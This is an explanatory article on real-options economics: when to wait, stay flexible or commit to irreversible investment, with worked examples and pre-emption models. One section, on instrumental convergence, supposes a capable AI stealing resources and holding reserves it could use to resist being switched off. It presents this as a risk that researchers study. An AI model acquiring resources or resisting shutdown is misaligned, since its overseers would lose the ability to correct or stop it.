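# Keeping Options Open or Committing to Specialised Investment: When Each Pays, and What It Implies for AI

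## What does it mean to keep options open or to commit?

Anyone whose resources could serve more than one purpose has to choose between flexibility and commitment. A company with cash can leave it in the bank, buy machinery that handles many products, or build a plant that makes one product cheaply and can do nothing else. Biologists see a similar contrast between species that live on one food and species that live on many, and engineers face the choice when they decide whether a chip should run any program or one kind of program very fast. AI safety researchers study the choice too, because some of them expect an AI with almost any goal to gather resources that are useful for everything.

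An option is the ability, without the obligation, to take some action later. A commitment is a use of resources that the owner cannot reverse, or can reverse only at a large loss. The economist Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) gives the example of a steel plant. The plant can only make steel, so when demand for steel falls, it loses value and the company can recover little by selling it to another steelmaker. Building the plant uses up, or in Pindyck's word "kills", the company's option to build it.

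Irreversibility usually comes from specialisation. A specialised asset is worth much more in one use, or with one partner, than in any other. *The Theory of the Firm as Governance Structure* (Williamson, 2002) gives as examples a die for stamping one distinctive metal shape and the skills a worker learns inside one firm. The die's owner can move it to its next best use only at a loss, and its value in that use is called its redeployment value. A general-purpose resource, such as money or an ordinary processor, keeps most of its value when it moves from one use to another. Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), calls the two kinds "specific" and "generic" assets, and his explanation of why firms make some things themselves and buy others depends largely on this difference.

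### A workshop and its tools

Suppose the owner of a small workshop can afford one tool for the coming season. Customers will bring either wood or metal, and the owner does not yet know which. A general tool cuts both, rather slowly, and earns 6 over the season either way. A woodworking tool earns 10 if the customers bring wood and 0 if they bring metal, and a metalworking tool does the reverse. The tools cost the same, and we assume for now that the owner cares only about average earnings.

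If the likelihood of wood is *p*, the woodworking tool earns 10*p* on average, which is more than the general tool's 6 when wood is more than 60% likely. The metalworking tool is best when wood is less than 40% likely. The general tool is best only between those two points, and that range widens the more the general tool earns. If it earned 8, the owner would have to be 80% sure of one material before specialising. If it earned less than 5, it would never be worth buying.

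The owner could instead wait a few weeks until the first orders show which material the season will bring, then buy the matching tool. This removes the risk of a mismatch but leaves less of the season. If a share *d* of the season's value survives the delay, waiting is worth 10*d*. (Economists often express the loss from delay as a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step it is delayed.) With wood 70% likely, buying the woodworking tool today is worth 7, so waiting is better if more than 70% of the value survives. If the delay loses a fifth of the season's value, waiting is worth 8. The extra 1 is the option value, the gain from deciding later with more information rather than deciding now. If the delay loses two-fifths, waiting is worth only 6, and the owner should commit now.

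| Likelihood of wood | Best purchase today | Average earnings | Waiting pays if more than this share survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | General tool | 6 | 60% |
| 60% | General or woodworking tool | 6 | 60% |
| 70% | Woodworking tool | 7 | 70% |
| 90% | Woodworking tool | 9 | 90% |

The choice depends on how certain the owner is about which condition will hold, how much less the general tool yields than the right specialised one (4 in this example), and how much the owner loses by delaying.

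News is rarely as reliable as the first orders in the example. Suppose the owner waits instead for a trade forecast that is right four times in five. Following it earns 8 on average before any loss from delay, so waiting beats the 7 available today only if more than seven-eighths of the season is left. A forecast that is right three times in five is worth nothing, because an owner who starts out 70% sure of wood would still think wood about 61% likely after a forecast of metal, and would buy the woodworking tool anyway. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, build their formal account on this link between the value of flexibility and the amount of information an agent expects to receive.

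The example also assumes that a mismatched tool is worth 0, which is harsh. If the owner could sell it for 3, committing to wood at a 70% probability would be worth 7.9, and waiting would be better only if more than 79% of the season remained. Once a mismatched tool sells for more than 2, the general tool is never the best buy, because a specialised tool averages more than the general tool's 6 even at 50% odds. A wrong commitment does little harm when it costs little to reverse, so the case for caution applies mainly to assets like the steel plant.

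An asset that many buyers could use does not always have a good resale price, though. Pindyck notes that office equipment, cars, trucks and computers can be used in any industry, yet resell well below their purchase cost, even when new. He attributes this to the "lemons" problem, in which buyers cannot tell good second-hand goods from bad ones and so offer little for any of them.

### Waiting, buying something general, and spreading

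People use "keeping one's options open" for several different things the workshop owner could do, and these have different drawbacks. Waiting loses time. The general tool performs worse than the right specialised tool in every season, including those in which the owner would have guessed right.

The owner could also put half the money into a small woodworking tool and half into a small metalworking one. If a half-sized tool earns half as much, the pair brings in 5 whatever the customers want. This is hedging, which means spreading resources over several possibilities so that no single outcome is ruinous. Hedging cannot earn more on average than putting everything on the likelier material, which here averages 7. But the pair never leaves the owner with a season of 0, and that may be worth the lower average to someone whose shop would close after one such season. The general tool also avoids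 a season of 0, and it earns 6, so here it is better than the pair. If it earned only 4, the pair would be the better insurance.

Hedging is not a substitute for waiting. Pindyck gives the example of a factory whose product will sell next year at a price nobody yet knows. The firm could remove that risk today by selling futures contracts (agreements to deliver later at a price fixed now), but this would not change the average value of building today, and waiting would still be worth more. Waiting lets the firm learn the price before deciding whether to build, while the contracts only smooth the result of a decision it has already made.

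Waiting and generality, by contrast, can be combined. Waiting usually means holding money, the most general resource, and Jones and Ostroy treat holding liquid assets and delaying irreversible investment as ways to preserve flexibility. Idle money earns nothing during the wait, but a general tool can be put to use. Suppose the owner buys the general tool today, uses it until the first orders arrive, then sells it for what it cost and buys the matching specialised tool. If the delay takes up a fifth of the season, this brings in 9.2, compared with 8 for waiting with idle money and 7 for committing at once. It works only if the general tool resells for close to its purchase price, which the lemons problem makes uncertain.

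In 1939, the economist George Stigler compared a plant that is certain to run at X units a week with one "designed to be passably efficient from X/2 to 2X units per week". He argued that the first will surely have the lower cost at X. Weiss (2001) quotes this passage in *Flexibility and Competition in U.S. Food Manufacturing Industries* to show that flexibility has a cost.

Suppose a single-output plant makes 100 units a week at $10 each, but its cost rises to $16 a unit at either 50 or 200 units, while a flexible plant makes any of these amounts at $12 a unit. In a steady week of 100 units, the single-output plant saves $200. In other weeks, when demand is equally likely to be 50 or 200 units, the flexible plant saves $500 on average. The flexible plant is therefore cheaper overall if demand differs from 100 units in more than two weeks out of seven. A manager who looked only at the steady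 weeks would see its extra cost but miss these savings.

The economist Josef Windsperger, drawing on Stigler, traces a plant's flexibility to two physical properties of the firm's inputs. The first is how finely they can be divided. For example, a firm with ten small machines can switch off five. The second is how well an indivisible input, such as one large furnace, adapts to a different rate of output.

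Weiss also tried to measure flexibility, using data on 299 American manufacturing industries from 1962 to 1989. He counted an industry as more flexible if the cost of making one more unit rose less steeply as output grew. Food manufacturers were more flexible than the rest by this measure. Weiss suggests that this is because perishable food is expensive to store, so a food company cannot easily meet a surge in orders from its warehouse and needs a plant that can adjust. His regressions do not test that explanation, and other features of the food industry could produce the same result. Still, the result is what one would expect if firms that cannot rely on stored goods rely more on adaptable plants.

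### Resources that help with almost any goal

For a firm, whether to hold or spend is a question of profit. It became a question about AI when some theorists argued that a capable AI would seek general-purpose resources whatever its goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this using the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses "drives" to mean tendencies that a sufficiently advanced system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the same paper, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) named the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and argued that an AI would try to acquire them because more of them helps with almost every goal. A chess robot needs computing power to search for moves and could use money to pay for chess books and tutors, and its goal includes no rule against stealing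 these resources.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), as the instrumental convergence thesis. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. The thesis is that reaching certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

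An agent can have reason to acquire resources even if its final goal is modest. Bostrom argues that an agent that cared only about one small volume of space could still use matter from elsewhere to build defences around it, or computers to work out how best to arrange it. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it cared about.

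Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, called these arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical. They and others, including Gallow in *Instrumental Divergence*, have since examined the arguments with formal tools and have not all reached the same conclusion.

The thesis leaves open in what form an agent would keep the resources it gathers, and for how long. The chess robot wants money to pay for tutors, so money it never spends doesn't help it win. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives a rule for spending called the resource balance principle, under which a rational system shifts resources among its parts until a little more would add the same amount to its expected success in each. If a reserve counts as one of those parts, the robot should hold money back only as long as the option to spend its last reserved dollar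 later is worth more than spending that dollar on a tutor now.

That comparison depends on the same quantities as the workshop owner's. The robot has one advantage over most human investors because it knows exactly what it wants. It may still not know which opponents it will meet, which training method works, or whether somebody is about to unplug it, and the value of waiting depends on this uncertainty about its circumstances.

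Bostrom himself describes agents for whom acquiring more resources would not be worthwhile. An agent without an easy way to acquire them may gain too little to justify the effort, and a late starter may have nothing left to acquire because rivals have taken everything within reach. His example for cognitive ability is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself there permanently. It then digests part of its own brain because it has less need for complex information processing.

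Keeping options open and committing pose different dangers to people living alongside such an AI. If it holds money, computing power and energy in reserve, it can use them for almost anything, including resisting an attempt to switch it off. If it had put the same resources into specialised chess hardware, it would have less to resist with, although it might have taken just as much from others to build that hardware.

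## When does it pay to wait before an investment that cannot be undone?

The workshop owner waited for one piece of news, the season's first orders. A firm thinking of building a factory rarely has such a date to wait for, because prices and costs keep changing and it can always learn more by waiting a little longer. Pindyck argues that the net present value rule, which business schools usually teach, gives the wrong answer when a firm can postpone an investment but cannot undo it. Under this rule, a firm estimates the project's future earnings, discounts the later ones, and invests if the total is at least the cost.

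### A factory and one uncertain price

In Pindyck's example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. At 10% interest, the expected earnings are worth $1,100 today, so building now has an expected gain of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected gain in today's money is $386. The firm should therefore wait, although building now would be profitable on average.

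The extra $86 is two gains minus one loss. By waiting, the firm loses this year's widget, worth $100. It gains about $73 in today's money by keeping its $800 for another year. It also avoids a 50% chance of owning a factory that cost $800 and is worth only $550. Half of that $250 loss, discounted by a year, is about $114.

Pindyck calculates that the firm should build at once instead of waiting if the factory costs less than $642, or if the likelihood of a price rise is above 88%.

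### How far above its cost should a project's value be?

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, replaced the single price change with a value that never stops moving. In their basic model, a firm can pay a fixed cost *I* at any time and receive a project worth *V*. It cannot get the cost back, and the opportunity never expires. The project's value changes according to

dV = αV dt + σV dz

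Here α is the expected growth rate, σ is the volatility (roughly the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change), and dz is a random shock that averages zero. The firm always knows the project's current value but is uncertain about its future value.

Since the opportunity never expires, the firm's problem looks the same on every date, and the best policy is to invest the first time *V* reaches some fixed level *C*. The firm then gains *C* − *I*. A higher *C* brings a larger gain, but later, and perhaps never. McDonald and Siegel show that a dollar paid on the day the value first reaches *C* is worth (V/C)^β today, where β is a number above 1. If β is 2 and *C* is twice today's value, for example, that dollar is worth 25 cents now. The option to invest is therefore worth

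(C − I) × (V/C)^β

Raising *C* by 1% increases the gain *C* − *I* by C/(C − I) per cent and reduces the discount term by about β per cent. At the best threshold, *V\**, these two effects cancel, so V\*/(V\* − I) = β. Rearranging gives

V\* = I × β/(β − 1)

The value of β comes from the interest rate, the volatility and the earnings lost by waiting. In Pindyck's notation,

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}

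where *r* is the risk-free interest rate and δ is the payout rate, meaning the completed project's yearly earnings as a share of its value. The firm goes without these earnings while it waits. For an apartment building, δ is the rent.

If *r* and δ are both 4%, the terms with *r* − δ vanish and β is 1/2 + √(1/4 + 0.08/σ²). With a volatility of 20%, σ² is 0.04, the square root is 1.5 and β is 2. The firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost.

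| Volatility | β | Invest when value reaches | Option's worth when value only equals cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 times cost | 13% of cost |
| 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 times cost | 25% of cost |
| 40% | 1.37 | 3.73 times cost | 45% of cost |

A volatility of 20% is not extreme. McDonald and Siegel put the American stock market's volatility at about 20% a year, and Pindyck calls 20% to 30% conservative for many projects.

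Suppose a project with 20% volatility costs $1 million and is worth $1.5 million today. Investing now gains $500,000, while the right to wait until the project is worth $2 million is worth $562,500. If the value has no tendency to rise or fall, there is a one in four chance that it never reaches $2 million and the firm never invests. Waiting is still better on average, because the firm can invest if the value rises and decline if it falls.

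This argument does not depend on investors disliking risk. McDonald and Siegel's 1986 article assumes well-diversified investors who do dislike risk, and waiting until benefits are twice the costs is still optimal for reasonable parameter values. With such investors, though, greater volatility does not always make the option more valuable. If a project's value tends to move with the stock market, investors also demand a higher return from it when it becomes more volatile, and this can outweigh the benefit of being able to turn the project down.

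Uncertainty affects how much a firm should build as well as when. In a numerical example from Pindyck (1986), *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm*, a firm that is certain of future demand should install 1.5 units of capacity. With 20% volatility and the same demand today, it should install only 0.67. Uncertainty makes each installed unit more valuable, since the firm can use it in good years and leave it idle in bad ones, but it raises the value of the option to add that unit later by even more.

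### Why only bad news matters

A wider range of outcomes includes better ones as well as worse ones, but only the worse ones affect a firm's decision to wait. Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) derives a rule under which a firm should commit only if the cost of delay exceeds the likelihood that it will learn next period that the commitment was a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. Good news does not enter this calculation, because a firm that receives it does not regret having built.

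Suppose the good price in the widget factory example were $250 instead of $150. Building now would gain $800 and waiting $886. Both figures are $500 higher than before, so the advantage of waiting is still $86. Now suppose the good price were $110 and the bad price $70. Building now would gain $200 and waiting $186, so the firm should build at once. A firm may therefore be right to delay a project worth $800 and go ahead immediately with one worth $200. Bernanke notes that such cases are easy to construct, and concludes that a positive net present value is an unreliable guide to irreversible commitments.

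Economists call this the bad news principle. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, traces the name to a 1983 article by Bernanke and extends the principle to profits that keep rising and falling. A firm that builds now and a firm that waits for better profits will both collect those better profits when they come, so they cancel out of the comparison. The two firms differ in the period before then, when the first earns whatever the project yields and the second puts off paying for it. Maoz points out that if a government caps only profits above the level at which a firm would enter a market, the project is worth less, but the firm should still enter at the same profit level as before.

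The principle takes today's earnings as given and concerns what may happen later. It is compatible with the threshold model, in which greater volatility makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, but it is the very bad ones that make waiting worthwhile.

### When waiting gains little

Waiting is useful only if the firm will learn something in the meantime. Bernanke concludes that a firm deciding whether to invest can ignore any uncertainty that will not shrink soon. If a firm does not know what its market will look like in thirty years, and will know no more next year, that uncertainty is no reason to delay.

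Bernanke uses an urn of black and white marbles to show how news becomes less valuable as evidence accumulates. The share of white marbles is the investor's estimate of how often conditions will be favourable. The investor adds a white marble after each favourable observation and a black one after each unfavourable observation. One more marble changes the estimate a lot when the urn holds three and hardly at all when it holds three hundred. Investors with few marbles should be more reluctant to commit, because the next observation may change their minds.

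Bernanke uses the same reasoning to explain why investment can collapse across a whole economy. In his example, foreign energy producers form a cartel, and nobody knows how long it will last. Firms can build energy-intensive or energy-saving machinery, but cannot convert one into the other. They may build neither until it is clearer whether the cartel will last, even though investing in new machinery seems better in every period than leaving resources idle.

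Waiting also forgoes more income when a finished project would earn a lot straight away. With interest at 4% and volatility at 20%, the investment threshold is 6.4 times cost at a payout rate of 1%, twice the cost at 4%, 1.39 times at 8% and 1.12 times at 20%. At still higher payout rates, the threshold approaches the cost, as in the ordinary net present value rule. If the payout rate were zero, the firm would lose nothing by waiting and should never invest.

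The threshold for investing is also lower when a project's value is likely to shrink, perhaps because rivals are coming. But McDonald and Siegel calculate that even when a firm expects the value to fall by 25% over the next year, it can be right to wait until the value exceeds the cost by as much as 20%.

In both the widget example and the threshold model, news arrives whether or not the firm invests. Some investments, however, create opportunities the firm would not otherwise have. Suppose the widget firm cannot build its factory this year, and can build it next year only if it spends $100 now on a pilot plant that earns nothing. The pilot secures an option worth $386, so building it leaves the firm $286 better off. McDonald (1998), in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, calls such projects "platform investments" and warns that waiting too long to make them could be harmful.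 Keeping an option open can therefore require a commitment now, though usually a smaller one than the full investment.

### Buying more later and selling out later

We have assumed so far that the firm can build later at today's price and recovers nothing if it builds by mistake. In practice, either assumption may be only partly true. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1996) treats the chance to add capacity later and the chance to sell it later as two separate options. The option to expand generally makes a firm less willing to invest today, because it can invest later instead, while the option to sell makes it more willing, because a mistake costs less.

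We can price both options in the widget example. Suppose first that the factory has no resale value but that building next year will cost more than $800. Waiting is still better only if next year's cost is below $990. Above that, the firm should build now, because expanding later would cost too much to make waiting worthwhile.

Suppose the factory will still cost $800 next year, but a firm that builds now can sell it if the widget price falls. Building now is better than waiting only if the resale price is above $740, more than nine-tenths of the original cost. A resale price below $550 makes no difference, because the firm would rather keep the factory and go on making widgets. If the firm could recover the full cost, waiting would save it only a year's interest, which is less than the $100 it would lose by not building now.

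McDonald similarly finds that, in the threshold model, being able to scrap a project for part of its cost does not significantly change the threshold unless the scrap value is close to the full cost. A modest resale value therefore does little to weaken the case for waiting.

Uncertainty makes the option to build later and the option to sell more valuable, so its effect on investment depends on which option matters more. Suppose the widget firm can sell its factory for $740 next year but has no chance to build later. Building now gains it $386. If the possible widget prices were $170 and $30 rather than $150 and $50, it would gain $486. Greater uncertainty makes this firm more willing to invest, because it earns more if the price rises and can sell the factory if the price falls. The claim that uncertainty delays investment therefore holds for firms that can easily buy later but cannot easily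 sell.

### Do firms actually behave this way?

In theory, as uncertainty rises, firms' investment opportunities should become more valuable even as firms invest less. Pindyck uses this to explain the behaviour of oil companies in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell but uncertainty about future prices rose. The companies paid more than ever for offshore leases and other oil-bearing land, while spending less on developing it and producing less oil. Lower oil prices could explain the cut in development but cannot easily explain the higher lease prices, which fit the idea that companies were paying for the right to drill later. This is a single episode, though, and other things may have pushed up lease prices.

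Mining offers a closer test, because a mine's main product has a public price. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* applies the theory to Canadian copper mines. It derives the value of a mine's options to add capacity, uses this to find the copper price that should trigger an investment, and compares that price with the mines' actual decisions. The results strongly favour the theory, and the model explains both the size and the timing of investments satisfactorily. The threshold model assumes that metal prices wander freely, but they may instead drift back towards a long-run average. Simulations with prices that do so suggest that the findings do not depend crucially on the assumption.

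However, a copper mine is a favourable case for the theory. Pindyck notes that the method of pricing these options works best where markets already trade the underlying risk, as they do for most commodities, and may fail for a product unlike any that exists. A company launching such a product has no market price from which to estimate volatility, so good results for copper do not show that the company would time its investment equally well.

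Experiments can test the bad news principle more directly, because the experimenter sets the good and bad outcomes. *Investment under Uncertainty* reports that the behaviour of students and professional traders in such experiments was "broadly consonant" with the theory, including the prediction that investors respond to the bad outcome and ignore the good one.

The effect looks smaller across whole economies. Pindyck and Solimano (1993), in *Economic Instability and Aggregate Investment*, measured uncertainty by how much the profit from an additional unit of capital fluctuates. More fluctuation affects investment as the theory suggests, but only moderately, and most strongly in developing countries. The effect may be modest because national figures combine steel plants with office buildings and delivery vans, which firms can resell more easily.

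The market value of companies also provides indirect evidence. In Pindyck's model of capacity, more than half the value of a firm facing volatility of 20% or more comes from its options to expand rather than its existing plant. Pindyck cites Kester's estimates for 15 firms in five industries, in which existing capital accounted for half or less of market value for most of the firms. The share was only a fifth to a third in electronics and computers, where demand was more volatile, and more than half in tyres and food processing. This pattern fits the model, but the sample is small and existing capital is hard to value.

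### How much precision does a firm need?

Few managers calculate β. Many use a hurdle rate, the minimum yearly return they must expect from a project before investing, and often set it well above what the money costs them. McDonald cites a 1987 survey by Summers in which 23% of firms discounted future earnings at more than 19% a year. Textbooks treat such high rates as a mistake because they lead firms to reject profitable projects. McDonald asked whether they might be a rough way of allowing for the value of waiting.

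He tested two simple rules on projects with a range of growth rates, volatilities and required returns. One rule is to invest when a project's return reaches 20% a year, and the other is to invest when its value reaches 1.5 times its cost. He then calculated how much of the option's value the firm would keep under each rule, compared with investing at the ideal threshold. In one case, investors require a 12% return, earnings do not grow on average, and volatility is 40%. The firm should ideally invest when the project's value reaches twice its cost. Under the 20% rule, the firm invests at 1.67 times the cost but still keeps 96% of the option's value.

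The table gives McDonald's results for four projects whose earnings do not grow on average, with a risk-free interest rate of 8%. All thresholds are multiples of the cost.

| Required return | Volatility | Best threshold | Thresholds that keep 90% of the option's value | Thresholds that keep half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 2.96 | 1.91 to 5.52 | 1.28 to 23.71 |
| 12% | 40% | 2.00 | 1.52 to 2.92 | 1.17 to 6.83 |
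| 12% | 30% | 1.63 | 1.35 to 2.12 | 1.12 to 3.81 |
| 20% | 30% | 1.32 | 1.19 to 1.53 | 1.07 to 2.09 |

When the option to wait is more valuable, a wider range of investment thresholds works nearly as well as the best one. Managers therefore have the most room for error on the projects where the ordinary net present value rule goes most badly wrong. Waiting too long usually costs less than investing too soon, and the worst policy McDonald considers is to invest as soon as a project's value equals its cost, as the net present value rule allows.

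McDonald concludes that the simple rules generally keep at least half of the option's value and often as much as 90%. The theory is therefore useful mainly for its advice to require a substantial margin over cost, and the exact size of that margin matters much less. A firm that somewhat misestimates volatility will lose little.

The same result makes the theory harder to test. If firms lose little by using a rough threshold, a firm that has never heard of option value may invest at nearly the same moments as one that has calculated β. McDonald does not claim to know why firms choose their hurdle rates. He suggests that managers copy practices that seem to work, which could lead them close to the best policy without knowing why it works.

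The simple rules fail in some conditions. If investors already require a 20% annual return, a 20% hurdle rate is the same as the net present value rule, and the firm loses the whole value of waiting. If managers ignore the chance that a rival will make the project worthless, a hurdle rate can lead them to wait when they should invest. McDonald also notes that natural resource prices may tend to return to an average, which makes waiting less valuable than the threshold model implies.

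The rules perform worst for projects with low volatility. A project with no volatility is like a bond, and the ordinary net present value rule is right for it. A firm that applies one high hurdle rate to all its projects will be roughly right about the risky ones but will wait too long on the safest.

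## How do rivals and long construction times change the value of waiting?

In the threshold model, the firm's opportunity never expires and nobody else can take it, but few firms are in that position. A firm that waits can lose the whole project if a rival builds first. Waiting for good news is also risky when a factory takes years to build, because the firm may have nothing to sell until the good times are over.

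The simplest way to model a rival is to treat its arrival as an event the firm cannot influence. The survey *Strategic investment under uncertainty* covers two versions, both of which give the firm a reason to invest earlier. A rival whose entry the firm can foresee raises the yearly cost of waiting, and a rival that may appear at any moment adds a risk of a sudden fall in profit. With interest and the payout rate at 4% and volatility at 20%, a firm with no rivals should wait until a project is worth twice its cost. That threshold falls to 1.6 times the cost if a rival has a 5% chance each year of taking the opportunity, and to 1.33 times if the chance is 20%.

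But a rival is another firm choosing its own moment, and its choice depends on what it expects the first firm to do.

### A race between two firms

In economics, pre-emption means investing early to get in before a rival. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) analysed it in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* as a game of timing between firms that could each adopt a new technology.

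Suppose two identical firms can each build one plant to serve a new market. A plant costs $1,000 today, and the cost falls steadily at 10% a year. A firm alone in the market earns $100 a year, while two firms earn $40 each. The interest rate is 10%, and nothing is uncertain, so the only reason to wait is that the plant will be cheaper later.

For a firm with no rival, a year's delay saves 20% of the cost of building, made up of a year's interest and a year's fall in the cost, but loses $100 of earnings. The two are equal when the cost reaches $500, about seven years from now, so the firm should build then. A firm entering a market that already has a plant would earn only $40 a year, so it should wait until the cost reaches $200, after about 16 years.

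Now suppose the two firms agree which of them will lead. The leader builds at $500 and has the market to itself for about nine years. The agreement is worth $130 to the leader and $40 to the follower in today's money. If it isn't binding, the follower can build a day before the leader and take the $130 itself. The leader would expect this and build earlier still, and so on.

The race stops when the cost is $800, a little over two years from now. A firm that builds at that point gains $50. A firm that lets its rival go first and builds much later also gains $50, valued at the same date, so neither has any reason to build sooner.

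| Situation | Cost when the first plant is built | Leader's gain in today's money | Follower's gain in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | $500 | $250 | – |
| Agreed order | $500 | $130 | $40 |
| Race | $800 | $40 | $40 |

In a duopoly, the race to invest first eliminates the leader's whole advantage, a result Fudenberg and Tirole describe as the threat of pre-emption equalising rents. The firms still wait a little, because being the follower has some value.

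Fudenberg and Tirole also found that firms can avoid the race if pre-emption gains them little. Suppose two firms share a market and earn $40 a year each. If one upgrades its plant alone, it earns $60 and its rival earns $20. If both upgrade, they earn $50 each. The rival would copy the upgrade once the cost fell to $150. A firm that upgraded at $200 would keep its lead for only about three years, and its extra earnings would be worth $125, less than its cost. Both firms do better to wait until the upgrade costs $50 and then adopt it together.

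When there are more than two firms, their rents need not be equal. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, show that if the late investors race hard enough against one another, the earlier ones lose their reason to pre-empt, and two or more firms invest at once. Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, find that pre-emption reduces the option value of waiting and may eliminate it. If each firm's investment also affects the other's profits, greater uncertainty can even bring investment forward.

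### What happens as more firms compete?

In these races, each firm invests once. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, instead studied competing firms that keep adding capacity as demand changes. He concluded that competition drastically erodes the value of waiting, so firms invest when net present value is only just above zero.

This seems to conflict with an earlier paper, *Investment in Competitive Equilibrium* (Leahy, 1993), which showed that a firm in a perfectly competitive industry can use the same investment rule as a firm that takes the price as given and ignores its rivals' future entry. That rule requires a large margin over cost, so competition appears not to reduce the margin.

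Both results hold because they measure the margin differently. Suppose a unit of capacity costs $100 and makes one widget a year, with interest at 4%. The widget price has a volatility of 20% and no upward or downward trend. A firm that ignores entry by rivals values a unit at 25 times the current widget price. Under the threshold rule, it waits until the widget price reaches $8, when it values a unit at $200.

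A firm that foresees entry knows that other firms will also build whenever the price reaches $8, so the price can fall but never rise above $8. A unit built when the price is $8 is therefore worth exactly the $100 it costs. A firm that ignores entry overvalues both the unit and the option to wait by $100, so it still builds at the right time. The firm that foresees entry doesn't build sooner, because at a price of $6 a unit is worth only about $94.

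Firms in a competitive industry still wait to invest, even though none of them profits from waiting. Steg (2009) proves in *Irreversible Investment in Oligopoly* that competitive firms enter when a planner would have them enter to maximise the total benefit to consumers and producers, minus the cost of building.

Grenadier's firms are between a monopoly and this competitive industry. Steg's equations give the price at which *n* equal firms build:

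price with n firms = competitive price × αn/(αn − 1)

Here α is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The results below assume that α is 1.5 and the competitive price is $8.

| Number of firms | Price at which they build | What a new $100 unit will earn, in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24.00 | $300 |
| 2 | $12.00 | $150 |
| 5 | $9.23 | $115 |
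| 10 | $8.57 | $107 |
| No limit | $8.00 | $100 |

The premium shrinks because each firm has a smaller share of the market to protect. A monopolist that adds a unit lowers the price of everything it already makes, which costs it $200 in this example. With ten firms, a new unit reduces the earnings of the industry's existing capacity by about $71, but the firm that builds it loses only about $7 of this, and the other nine lose the rest.

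### Can two firms keep the premium?

Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, object that Grenadier's equilibrium requires firms to ignore what their rivals do. Each firm chooses a plan at the start that responds to changes in demand, but not to a rival that builds more than expected.

Suppose two firms both plan to build when the price reaches $12, but one starts at $11.90 and adds enough capacity to stop the price rising further. The other firm would see that the price had not reached $12 and hold back. The early firm would then take all the industry's growth, paying $100 for units worth nearly $150. The other firm's best reply is to build at $11.80, and the undercutting continues down to $8. Back and Paulsen conclude that when firms can react to each other, the competitive outcome is an equilibrium and the option to delay is worth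 nothing, however few firms there are.

Later work found other equilibria. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (Steg, 2024) confirms that if two firms build whenever the price reaches a fixed level, that level must be the competitive one. But firms can also let the level depend on how big they are. In Steg's equilibrium, the larger the bigger firm becomes, the lower the price at which both firms build from then on. This deters each firm from adding extra capacity, because doing so would lower its own future prices. In the widget example, two equal firms could start by building at any price from $8 up to $12, and the price at which they build would fall towards $8 as they grew.

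Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, finds an equilibrium that produces Grenadier's outcome even though firms can react. The smaller firm builds just enough to forestall the larger one, so trying to grab the market is unprofitable. Novy-Marx also describes a collusive equilibrium in which the firms share a monopolist's profits, and takes no general position on which equilibrium firms would choose. Even with only two rivals, then, the theory allows anything from no premium to a monopolist's premium.

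Bo and Sterken (2000), in *Do Firms Wait to Invest?*, offer some evidence that firms with more market power wait more before investing. They estimated investment thresholds for 77 listed Dutch manufacturers between 1984 and 1997 and found that, on average, firms did wait. But the thresholds are rough, because each rests on at most 14 years of a firm's profits. The average threshold was a project value of 11 times cost, and the highest was 735 times. They also found no convincing link between waiting and their two indirect measures of irreversibility, so the study supports the role of market power better than the rest of the theory.

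### When building takes years

In all these models, new capacity is ready as soon as a firm pays for it. Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed in 1996 that a long construction time can reverse the usual effect of uncertainty, so that firms start building sooner when the market is less predictable.

Suppose a product will sell for three years, starting two years from now. A plant to make it costs $400, with $100 due when construction starts and $300 a year later. In a year, the firm will learn whether the plant would earn $180 or $60 a year, which are equally likely. The interest rate is zero.

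If the plant takes a year to build, the firm should wait for the news. It can then build only if the news is good, still sell for all three years, and gain $70 on average. If the plant takes two years, a firm that waits misses the first year of sales. Even after good news, a $400 plant would bring in only $360, so waiting is worth nothing.

Starting now gains the firm $20 on average. After good news, it finishes the plant and makes $140. After bad news, it stops and loses the $100 it has spent.

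If the firm knew that the plant would earn $120 a year, the average of the two possibilities, it would not build at all. If the possible earnings were $220 and $20, starting now would gain $80 and waiting would gain $20. Greater uncertainty favours an early start here because the firm can lose no more than its first payment, while a larger market increases the earnings it would miss by waiting.

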